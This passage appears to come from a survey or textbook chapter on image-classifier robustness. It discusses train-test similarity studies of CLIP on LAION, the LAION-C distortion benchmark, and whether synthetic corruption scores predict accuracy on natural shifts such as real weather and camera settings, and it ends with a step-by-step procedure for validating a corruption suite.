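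To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang et al. (2022) needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and this text. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the photographs and their class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on natural shifts. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

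They also tried the opposite, keeping the web images and discarding most of the language. They took a network pretrained on the YFCC-15M images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M. The two models had similar effective robustness.

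The remaining two possible causes, the wording of the class texts and the training objective, also had little effect. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred wordings, some with random words around the class name. Some wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

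Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution. The evidence against captions as a cause is less complete than the rest, because the models trained on the recovered Flickr text reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Captions might matter more with better models, though the YFCC-15M result makes this less likely. Part of the apparent robustness may come from using ImageNet as the clean test set, as Shi and colleagues found for web-trained models in general.

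The training distribution could explain a model's robustness in two ways. Varied images may teach the model features that work under many shifts, or the training set may contain images like those in the test.

### Removing images that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. They measured how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings in a CLIP model, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

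$$s(t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \cos\big(e(t), e(x)\big)$$

LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. For the standard ImageNet test photographs, the figures were 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set. Near-duplicates may therefore slightly raise the clean accuracy of ImageNet-trained models as well.

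A CLIP model trained on LAION classified sketches more accurately when a similar image was in its training set. Its accuracy was 35% when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% for sketches with duplicates. This doesn't show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because a sketch with many close matches may also be a typical, easy one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP:

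1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates or very similar images, and added the ImageNet training photographs with simple captions.
2. For each test image, they measured the similarity of the closest ImageNet training photograph.
3. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

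By this measure, the test images were then no more familiar to CLIP than to a model trained on ImageNet.

| Training set | Images removed | Standard ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M with ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
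| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy as CLIP would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scored about 36 points more than that before the most similar images were removed from its training data and about 31 points more afterwards, so those images account for only about 5 points of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images doesn't explain most of CLIP's performance. But they noted that removing sketches of dogs had left sketches of cats and other objects in the training data.

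### Removing a whole style

The group went further in a 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues), and removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the confidence threshold so that 98% of accepted images were correctly classified. The classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions in LAION-200M.

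They then trained CLIP models on the 57 million natural images and on 57 million random LAION images. They also cleaned the test sets so that the natural ones held only natural images and the rendition ones only renditions. On natural images, the model trained on natural images was slightly more accurate than the one trained on random images (39.7% against 37.0%). On renditions, it scored 17.8%, against 39.6% for the model trained on random images. Training sets of 4 to 57 million images gave a similar ratio.

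The two experiments removed different images, so this result doesn't contradict the 2023 one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their style classifiers on the 2023 training set and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of LAION-200M before any removal. That left more than 11 million renditions for CLIP to learn from. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP needs to train on many sketches to do well on the test, but that none of them has to closely resemble a test sketch.

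The strict classifiers also discarded most of the ambiguous images, so the natural set was missing those as well as clear renditions. But when the researchers replaced 13 million of its images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, which is good evidence that the missing renditions were the main cause of the low accuracy. CLIP can still transfer some knowledge between styles, since 17.8% is far better than guessing. The study covers only this kind of shift, so it doesn't show how much CLIP's accuracy on blurred or noisy images depends on having seen such images in training.

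Some images in the rendition test sets were not clear renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images the researchers labelled by hand, 859 were clear renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The model trained without renditions scored 22.0% on the uncleaned rendition sets and 17.8% on the cleaned ones. Anyone measuring accuracy on an unseen style should therefore check the test images as well as the training data.

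### LAION-C

If web images already contain ordinary blur and fog, a designer can try distortions that hardly ever occur there. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, created six, each at five intensities:

| Distortion | What the program does | Setting, intensity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tile size 4 → 28 |
| Glitched | Moves strips of the image sideways and shifts the colour channels | 4 → 20 regions |
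| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, slightly bent vertical lines | 224 → 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 → 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches from other photographs | 100 → 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker | Brightness change of 50 → 150–255 |

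They applied these distortions to ImageNet validation photographs. They also grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. Each broad class has 273 photographs, which gives about 131,000 distorted images in total. Li and colleagues removed photographs that also showed an object from another of the 16 classes.

They tested 58 vision models, from older ResNets to large models pre-trained on web images. To convert 1,000-class ImageNet predictions into 16 broad classes, they averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each broad class and chose the broad class with the highest average.

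Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar damage. They also found that models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Finally, they measured how far each test set was from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID:

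$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets of images, in this case from a CLIP model, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The search is good evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is new. Photo mosaics and glitch art are popular online, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a public program for making glitch art, so LAION probably has some examples of both. FID has a different weakness because it compares whole collections. A folder of only dog photographs from LAION would be far from LAION as a whole, even though a model trained on LAION would have seen every picture in it.

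### Checking that the images are still classifiable

At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, so a model could fail because the image no longer contains enough information. To check this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pre-trained on LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions.

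| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 42.8 |

Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, for example, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on mosaics reached only 47.7% at the highest intensity, and Li and colleagues suspect the strongest mosaics and stickers may be too hard.

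The fine-tuned model may not have recognised the objects, though. It could have used the background, such as the water around a boat, and Li and colleagues think it probably relied on cues that people don't use. They also describe the fine-tuned accuracies as an upper limit that no normal model can be expected to reach. But another model in their tests scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard without this fine-tuning, above the fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

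### Is a harder test a newer one?

Li and colleagues reason that if models do well on one test set and badly on another, the harder one is probably less like the models' training data. This is weak evidence that LAION-C differs from that data, because they chose its distortions partly for being hard. They started with a larger pool, found that models coped well with the simpler distortions, and picked more challenging ones. They then set the top intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance. Models would therefore have struggled with LAION-C however familiar its distortions were.

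Both test sets should be new to a network trained only on ImageNet, which makes it a useful comparison. Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 19.9% on LAION-C, where random guessing among 16 classes gives about 6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 38% on ImageNet-C, even though it has to choose among 1,000 classes. The training recipes differ, but LAION-C is clearly much harder for these networks, so it would probably be harder for web-trained models too, regardless of what their training data contained.

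Novel images can also be easy. The luminance checkerboard is as artificial as the other distortions, but several of the large models scored above 90% on it.

The fine-tuning results are a better guide to novelty because they show how much of the difficulty training can remove. Fine-tuning removes nearly all of it for vertical lines but leaves about a third of the sticker images misclassified, which suggests that much of the stickers' difficulty comes from lost information. Fine-tuning can also help with a familiar corruption, so a proper test would fine-tune the same model on ImageNet-C corruptions and compare the gains. Another option is to use an ImageNet-trained network to match the artificial set to ImageNet-C in difficulty, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-C-bar, and then test whether web-trained models do worse on the artificial set.

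LAION-C is therefore a demanding test with distortions that are probably rare on the web, but nobody has measured how rare. It also ranks models in a similar order to ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both.

### People against models

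Early studies, including those by Geirhos and colleagues, found that people recognised distorted images far better than networks did. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on LAION-C with 19 students in a darkened room. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. After practising with other distortions, each student classified 600 images, making 11,400 trials in total. Students earned a small bonus for doing well.

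| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best listed model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best people averaged 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% on a smaller sample of the images.

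The models' lead on the last three distortions is too large to be chance. On the first three, the differences are small and the human figures are uncertain. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six people, each with about 300 images, and the 55.2% combines results from several students. The time limit may also have held people back.

The comparison shows that the largest models handle these distortions far better than older networks do. The ResNets in Li and colleagues' main results all scored below 25%. That doesn't mean the largest models see as people do. Some still named the right class when stickers hid almost the whole object, probably because they could use the background.

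### Current scores

*DINOv3* gives results for several large models on the older test sets. The researchers froze each model and trained a linear layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Meta's PE-Core and Google's SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The ImageNet-C column shows an error score, so lower is better.

| Model | Standard ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
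|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| PE-Core | 89.3 | 22.7 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 66.4 |

PE-Core and SigLIP 2 are almost equal on standard ImageNet and exactly equal on ImageNet-R, but 7.3 points apart on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C can therefore still separate strong models, even if all of them were trained on images with similar corruptions. However, it can no longer show how a model handles a corruption that was absent from its training data.

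Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report more recent zero-shot results in *IronViT*. They compared two versions of their model with C-RADIOv4 and with smaller versions of PE-Core and SigLIP 2 than those in the table above.

| Test set | Lowest of five models (%) | Highest of five models (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 81.1 | 83.8 | 2.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 2.9 |
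| ImageNet-R | 93.5 | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.9 | 76.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 79.9 | 90.2 | 10.4 |

ImageNet-R is close to saturated for models like these, which all score near the top of the scale. They score higher on it than on standard ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from instead of 1,000, so the higher scores don't show that paintings are easier to classify than photographs. ImageNet-A still separates the models best, although the highest score Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2021 was 28.2%.

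Published scores on LAION-C in 2025 covered a much wider range, from 19.2% to 67.5%. Li and colleagues also report a standard deviation of about 27 points across nine models pre-trained on LAION images, compared with about 10 on other shifted test sets. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between intensity levels, because the average scores they list for these models range only from 36.4% to 57.3%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the 2025 scores can't show whether LAION-C is still hard for the best systems.

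Corruption tests are also less common for general-purpose models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* describes their robustness as less systematically studied than that of classifiers.

Label errors make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes. Of these, 37.9% showed objects from more than one ImageNet class and 4.3% showed none. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 90%. Part of GPT-4o's gain comes from the scoring, which counts any answer as correct if an image has no valid label. Still, a model trained on ImageNet has probably learned some patterns in how its images were labelled, which would also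 help it on ImageNet-C, because the corrupted images keep the original labels.

### When the training data are secret

OpenAI never published CLIP's 400 million training images, and Huang and colleagues drew partly on in-house collections. Outsiders can't search such data for near-duplicates or retrain the model without certain images, but they can still ask the developers specific questions:

- Did they remove copies of the test images, and how did they define a copy?
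- Which images did their quality filters reject? Huang and colleagues discarded severely blurred or degraded images, so their model may have seen less strong blur than one trained on unfiltered web data.
- Did they add images to cover particular subjects or styles? Huang and colleagues retrieved about 1.5 million images that resembled examples from domains they wanted to cover.
- Did they train the model to imitate other models? IronViT learned from PE-Core and DINOv3, among others, so it may have gained from images that only those models saw.

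If the developers don't answer, a tester can search a public collection such as LAION. Anything common there is probably common in an undisclosed web collection too. Finding nothing is less informative, because the developers may have used other sources.

A tester can also make new distortions, as Zhang and colleagues did with their six sensor and transmission faults. Before running any model, they compared clean and distorted copies of 500 images from each dataset and aimed for a PSNR of about 25 decibels at the mildest level and 12 to 14 at the harshest. This avoids choosing distortions because models fail on them, though the new faults were often harsher than the ImageNet-C corruptions at the top level. Developers can train on new distortions once they have the code, so the tester should keep it private until the test is over.

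Testers can also take new photographs. Wei and colleagues tested 44 models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and prints, under 216 conditions in total. If a tester takes such photographs after a model's training has ended, those exact files can't have been in the training data. But the training data may include the original pictures, as well as other photographs with similar glare or screen patterns. Photographing new objects avoids the overlap with the original pictures, but not the overlap in these visual effects.

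Private labels also give some protection. Kisel and colleagues ran their tests before publishing their new labels, so no model could have learned them. However, the models could have trained on the photographs, which had been public for years. If a model is available only through a company's servers, the tester has to send the images to the company, and should either get its agreement not to train on them or use each image only once.

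## Testing whether corruption scores predict accuracy on natural shifts

Corrupted images are much cheaper to produce than real photographs taken in fog or at night. Developers therefore often use a corruption score to forecast how a classifier will do in practice. Such a forecast can rest on any of three claims:

- *Raw correlation:* models with higher accuracy on corrupted images also have higher accuracy on naturally shifted ones.
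- *Adjusted correlation:* models that do better on corrupted images than their clean accuracy predicts also do better than predicted on the natural shift.
- *Transfer of gains:* a change in training that raises accuracy on corrupted images also raises it on the natural shift.

Raw correlation is the easiest to find and the least useful, because clean accuracy alone may predict the natural result just as well. In this invented example, ordinary models score 30 points below their clean accuracy on corruptions and 12 points below it on a natural shift:

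| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Accuracy on natural shift (%) | Corruptions, compared with trend | Natural shift, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 34 | 49 | +4 | +1 |
| B | 70 | 36 | 59 | −4 | +1 |
| C | 80 | 46 | 67 | −4 | −1 |
| D | 90 | 64 | 77 | +4 | −1 |

The last two columns have a correlation of exactly zero, so once a model's clean accuracy is known, its corruption score adds nothing to a forecast of its accuracy on the natural shift. The correlation of 0.94 between the two shifted accuracies is therefore not strong support for the corruption test.

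### Correlations across ImageNet models

To measure the adjusted correlation, Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness (its accuracy above the usual trend) on 38 kinds of corruption, four adversarial attacks and each natural shift. They left the standard models out of the correlations because they had used those models to define the trend.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
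|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 means robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. For the first set of video frames, the share is about 37%. Taori and colleagues did not establish why robustness on video frames is more predictable. Frames are often blurred or compressed, which would make them more like the corrupted images, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

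The ImageNetV2 correlation may be somewhat too low. Few accurate models are more than two points above the trend on that test set, so sampling error accounts for a fair part of the differences between them, which weakens any correlation. The result also depends on which models are included. On ImageNet-R, the correlation with corruption robustness rises from 0.35 to 0.76 when only models that use a robustness method other than adversarial training, and no extra training data, are counted.

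Averaging many corruptions could hide one that predicts well, so Taori and colleagues also checked them individually. None predicted every natural shift. For ImageNetV2, brightness and saturation had the highest correlations (0.56 and 0.55), while the correlation for Gaussian noise was close to zero. A corruption's predictive value can also depend on the code used to apply it. The brightness and saturation figures come from the published ImageNet-C files, and they fell to 0.34 and 0.35 when the researchers applied the corruptions with their own code. For ObjectNet, the correlation with brightness fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

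Scores on the tests that use the worst of several neighbouring video frames correlated positively with robustness to attacks (0.84 and 0.70) but negatively with robustness to fog and contrast (around −0.6). Networks trained against attacks probably explain both results, because they are consistent from frame to frame but unusually poor at low contrast.

### When training on a corruption doesn't help

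Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes, such as brightness and saturation, and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues later found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They point out that the earlier analysis did not fully account for clean accuracy, which tends to raise both scores, and that the two teams prepared their video data differently. Even when accuracy under a synthetic change predicts robustness on natural shifts well, training on that change may not improve robustness.

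They also tested transfer directly, using a network trained on images with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 points for an ordinary network. On video, the natural shift, its accuracy fell by 18 points and the ordinary network's by 19, so the training hardly helped there.

Training on other corruptions did help on one of the video sets, YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50's accuracy on single frames rose by 6.3 points with training on JPEG compression and by 4.0 with training on Gaussian noise. Both networks were above the trend, so better clean accuracy doesn't explain the gains. But the same training didn't consistently help on the other natural shifts.

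### The case for transfer

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They argued that, contrary to earlier claims, larger models and data augmentation can improve robustness on real shifts. Their best evidence comes from ResNet-50 networks with different training but similar clean accuracy, which they tested on ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and on a set of real blurry photographs. The scores below are errors, so lower is better.

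| Training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Simulated blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pre-training on ten times as much data | 22.4 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
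| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points while clean error rose slightly, so the gain reflects transfer rather than better clean accuracy. An overall corruption score still wouldn't have predicted which methods help most. Pre-training and AugMix have almost the same mean corruption error, but AugMix reduced ImageNet-R error by 5.0 points and pre-training by only 1.1.

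Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that simulated blur tracks performance on real blur, because the two rank the networks similarly. The sizes of the gains match less closely. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur, while pre-training cut it by 6 points on simulated blur and 3.9 on real blur. The augmented network's gain was more than three times the pre-trained network's on simulated blur, but less than twice on real blur. A developer could use simulated blur to rank these networks, but not to estimate how many fewer mistakes they would make on real blurry photographs.

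The ranking also includes a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which had the highest error on both kinds of blur (74% and 71.6%). Its error on clean images was already 46.2%, so its last place on both tests is weak evidence that error on one kind of blur predicts error on the other.

Augmentation did not help everywhere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it made no marked difference on two further natural shifts:

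- StreetView StoreFronts, where models identify 20 kinds of business and the test images differ in country, year or camera.
- DeepFashion Remixed, where models identify clothing and the test images differ in the size of the item, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the item is hidden.

On ImageNet-A, the photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%.

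### Where the two studies disagree

Much of the dispute is about what counts as robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues count a larger network's lower error on shifted images as an improvement. For example, the ImageNet-R error is 58.7% for a ResNet-152 and 63.9% for a ResNet-50. But the ResNet-152 also has a lower clean error, and Taori and colleagues count only the accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts. They fit that prediction partly to larger ordinary networks, so those networks as a group can't exceed it.

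The two teams agree on the main facts about DeepAugment. When Taori and colleagues added the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix to their study, its effective robustness was 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment provided none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. These results support both Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that training with augmentation can help on a natural shift and Taori and colleagues' claim that the average corruption score doesn't predict which shifts it will help on.

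Mintun and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. They expect performance on a synthetic corruption to carry over to a real one if both have similar effects on an image's low-level structure, such as its colours and textures. The two studies used different shifts, so their synthetic images may have resembled their natural ones to different degrees. Mintun and colleagues did not test this on real images, but it fits some of the results. Simulated blur resembles real blur, and DeepAugment distorts textures, which also differ between photographs and paintings. But blur and noise filters do not reproduce the differences between shops in different countries.

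*DINOv3* reports that DINOv2 did better than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C but worse on ImageNet-R. This may be because their training images differed, so a correlation measured on models trained only on ImageNet may not hold for models trained on web images.

### Real weather

The strongest recent support for synthetic corruptions comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in and around Germany. They list 26 combinations of architecture and feature-extracting network for this dataset, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

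They ran each model on synthetic and real shifts. The synthetic shifts were the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied to Cityscapes validation images at severity 3. The real shifts came from ACDC, a set of street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, and mIoU is the average over classes.

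| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, although not for every type of corruption. However, their correlations are not corrected for performance on clean images. The models span eight years of progress, so some are much better at segmentation than others, which alone could make the two scores rise together. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same university, found that segmentation models with better scores on clean images also tended to do better on corrupted ones.

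The standard formula for partial correlation shows how much this could matter:

$$r_{SN\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SN} - r_{SC}\,r_{NC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{NC}^2)}}$$

$r_{SN}$ is the raw correlation between the synthetic and natural scores. $r_{SC}$ and $r_{NC}$ are their respective correlations with the clean score, and $r_{SN\cdot C}$ is the correlation that remains after removing the part of both scores that the clean score predicts. The raw correlation of 0.759 would fall to 0.62 if $r_{SC}$ and $r_{NC}$ were both 0.6, and to 0.13 if they were both 0.85. The published correlation is compatible with either case, so it supports using corruptions to rank segmentation models but doesn't show that corruption scores measure anything beyond general quality.

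The brightness corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker, so there was little reason to expect scores on one to predict accuracy on the other. Synthetic fog, unlike real fog, does not vary with distance, which may help explain its weak correlation with real fog. More surprisingly, frost correlated more strongly with real fog than synthetic fog did, though this may be chance. Treating the 26 models as independent gives overlapping 95% confidence intervals of about 0.40 to 0.84 for frost and −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog.

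Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow doesn't look much like real snow to a person, yet it has the highest correlation in the table. Designers should therefore measure whether a corruption predicts results under the natural shift, rather than judge it by how realistic it looks.

### Real cameras and lighting

Real weather also changes the scene, because snow covers the road and fewer people are out. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) set out to isolate the effects of light and camera settings. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the ceiling lights on and off, also varying the camera's ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

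Baek and colleagues found that the usual digital augmentations do not cover the variation in these photographs. When they added real variations in light and camera settings to the training data, alongside the digital augmentations, models did better on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. Gains can transfer from real camera shifts to synthetic corruptions, but this experiment doesn't establish transfer in the other direction, which is what developers usually hope for.

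A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it differently from how it affects an ordinary object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, to address this. It has 192,000 photographs of printed pictures and six lighting conditions instead of two (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025).

In a follow-up study, *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) show that how a picture is photographed can matter as much as the light. They took 20 of the pictures behind ImageNet-ES Diverse, printed and photographed them again in four ways, and ran 12 classifiers on the new photographs. They compared the camera's automatic exposure with Lens, a method from the original study that chooses the exposure at which the classifier is most confident.

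| Set-up | Accuracy with automatic exposure (%) | Accuracy with Lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| Original dataset, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 |

A larger print raised accuracy by 32 points with the camera, lights and distance unchanged. Lens was 20.6 points better than automatic exposure on the original photographs but slightly worse in all four new set-ups. Yuan and colleagues used a different camera and different lights from the original study, so they can't say what caused the reversal. The accuracies are also imprecise because the test used only 20 pictures.

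Small prints lose fine detail, so scores on a synthetic corruption such as pixelation might correlate well with accuracy on a test set of photographed prints because of the printing, even if pixelation has nothing to do with the lighting that the test is meant to cover. That correlation would not show that the corruption suite predicts accuracy under changes in lighting.

A model could also use camera settings as a clue to the label if, for example, a tester photographs all the cats with one setting and all the dogs with another. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that a simple classifier, given only the internal representations of frozen image models, identified the ISO, shutter speed and aperture of ImageNet-ES photographs far more often than chance.

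### Validating a corruption suite for one use

No corruption suite has proved to be a good predictor of accuracy on natural shifts in general, so a designer has to validate one for a particular use, such as a harbour camera that must identify types of boat in fog.

1. Decide what the corruption score is for. Choosing among existing models requires a correlation, ideally one that clean accuracy doesn't explain. Choosing a training method requires evidence that gains transfer. Estimating the error rate in fog requires real foggy images, because even a perfect correlation doesn't make the two error rates equal.
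2. Collect real images of the natural shift, along with clear-weather images from the same cameras. Use many separate occasions, because a thousand frames from one foggy morning are close to a single example. Spread the classes evenly over cameras and settings, and have people confirm the labels.
3. Choose the corruptions and their severities before running any models. Mintun and colleagues' advice is to look for transforms that are as similar as possible to the real corruption, which a designer can measure from a network's features. Include a few that should be irrelevant, such as saturation, for comparison. If those predict accuracy in fog equally well, the suite is probably measuring general quality.
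4. Gather models that vary in clean accuracy and in training method. Several sizes of the same network add little. It takes a lot of models to measure a correlation precisely: with 25 independent ones and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.75.
5. Calculate the raw correlation and the adjusted one, and plot both. Check whether one unusual group, such as networks trained against attacks, accounts for the result. If the adjusted correlation is near zero, clean accuracy would be just as good a guide.
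6. Test for transfer with pairs of models that differ only in the training method, and calculate how much of the gain survives:

$$T = \frac{\text{fall in error on the natural shift}}{\text{fall in error on the corruptions}}$$

For DeepAugment with AugMix on blur, $T$ is 7/20, or 0.35. Use several methods and several training runs of each.

7. Confirm the result on new models and new natural images. This is essential if the designer tried many corruptions and kept the best. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Among 15 unrelated corruptions, there is a 54% chance that at least one would reach it.
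8. Publish the coefficients with the models, the natural images and the version of the corruption code. Repeat the validation when the camera changes, or when the candidate models come from a new kind of training data.

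## Reading the errors for signs of brittleness

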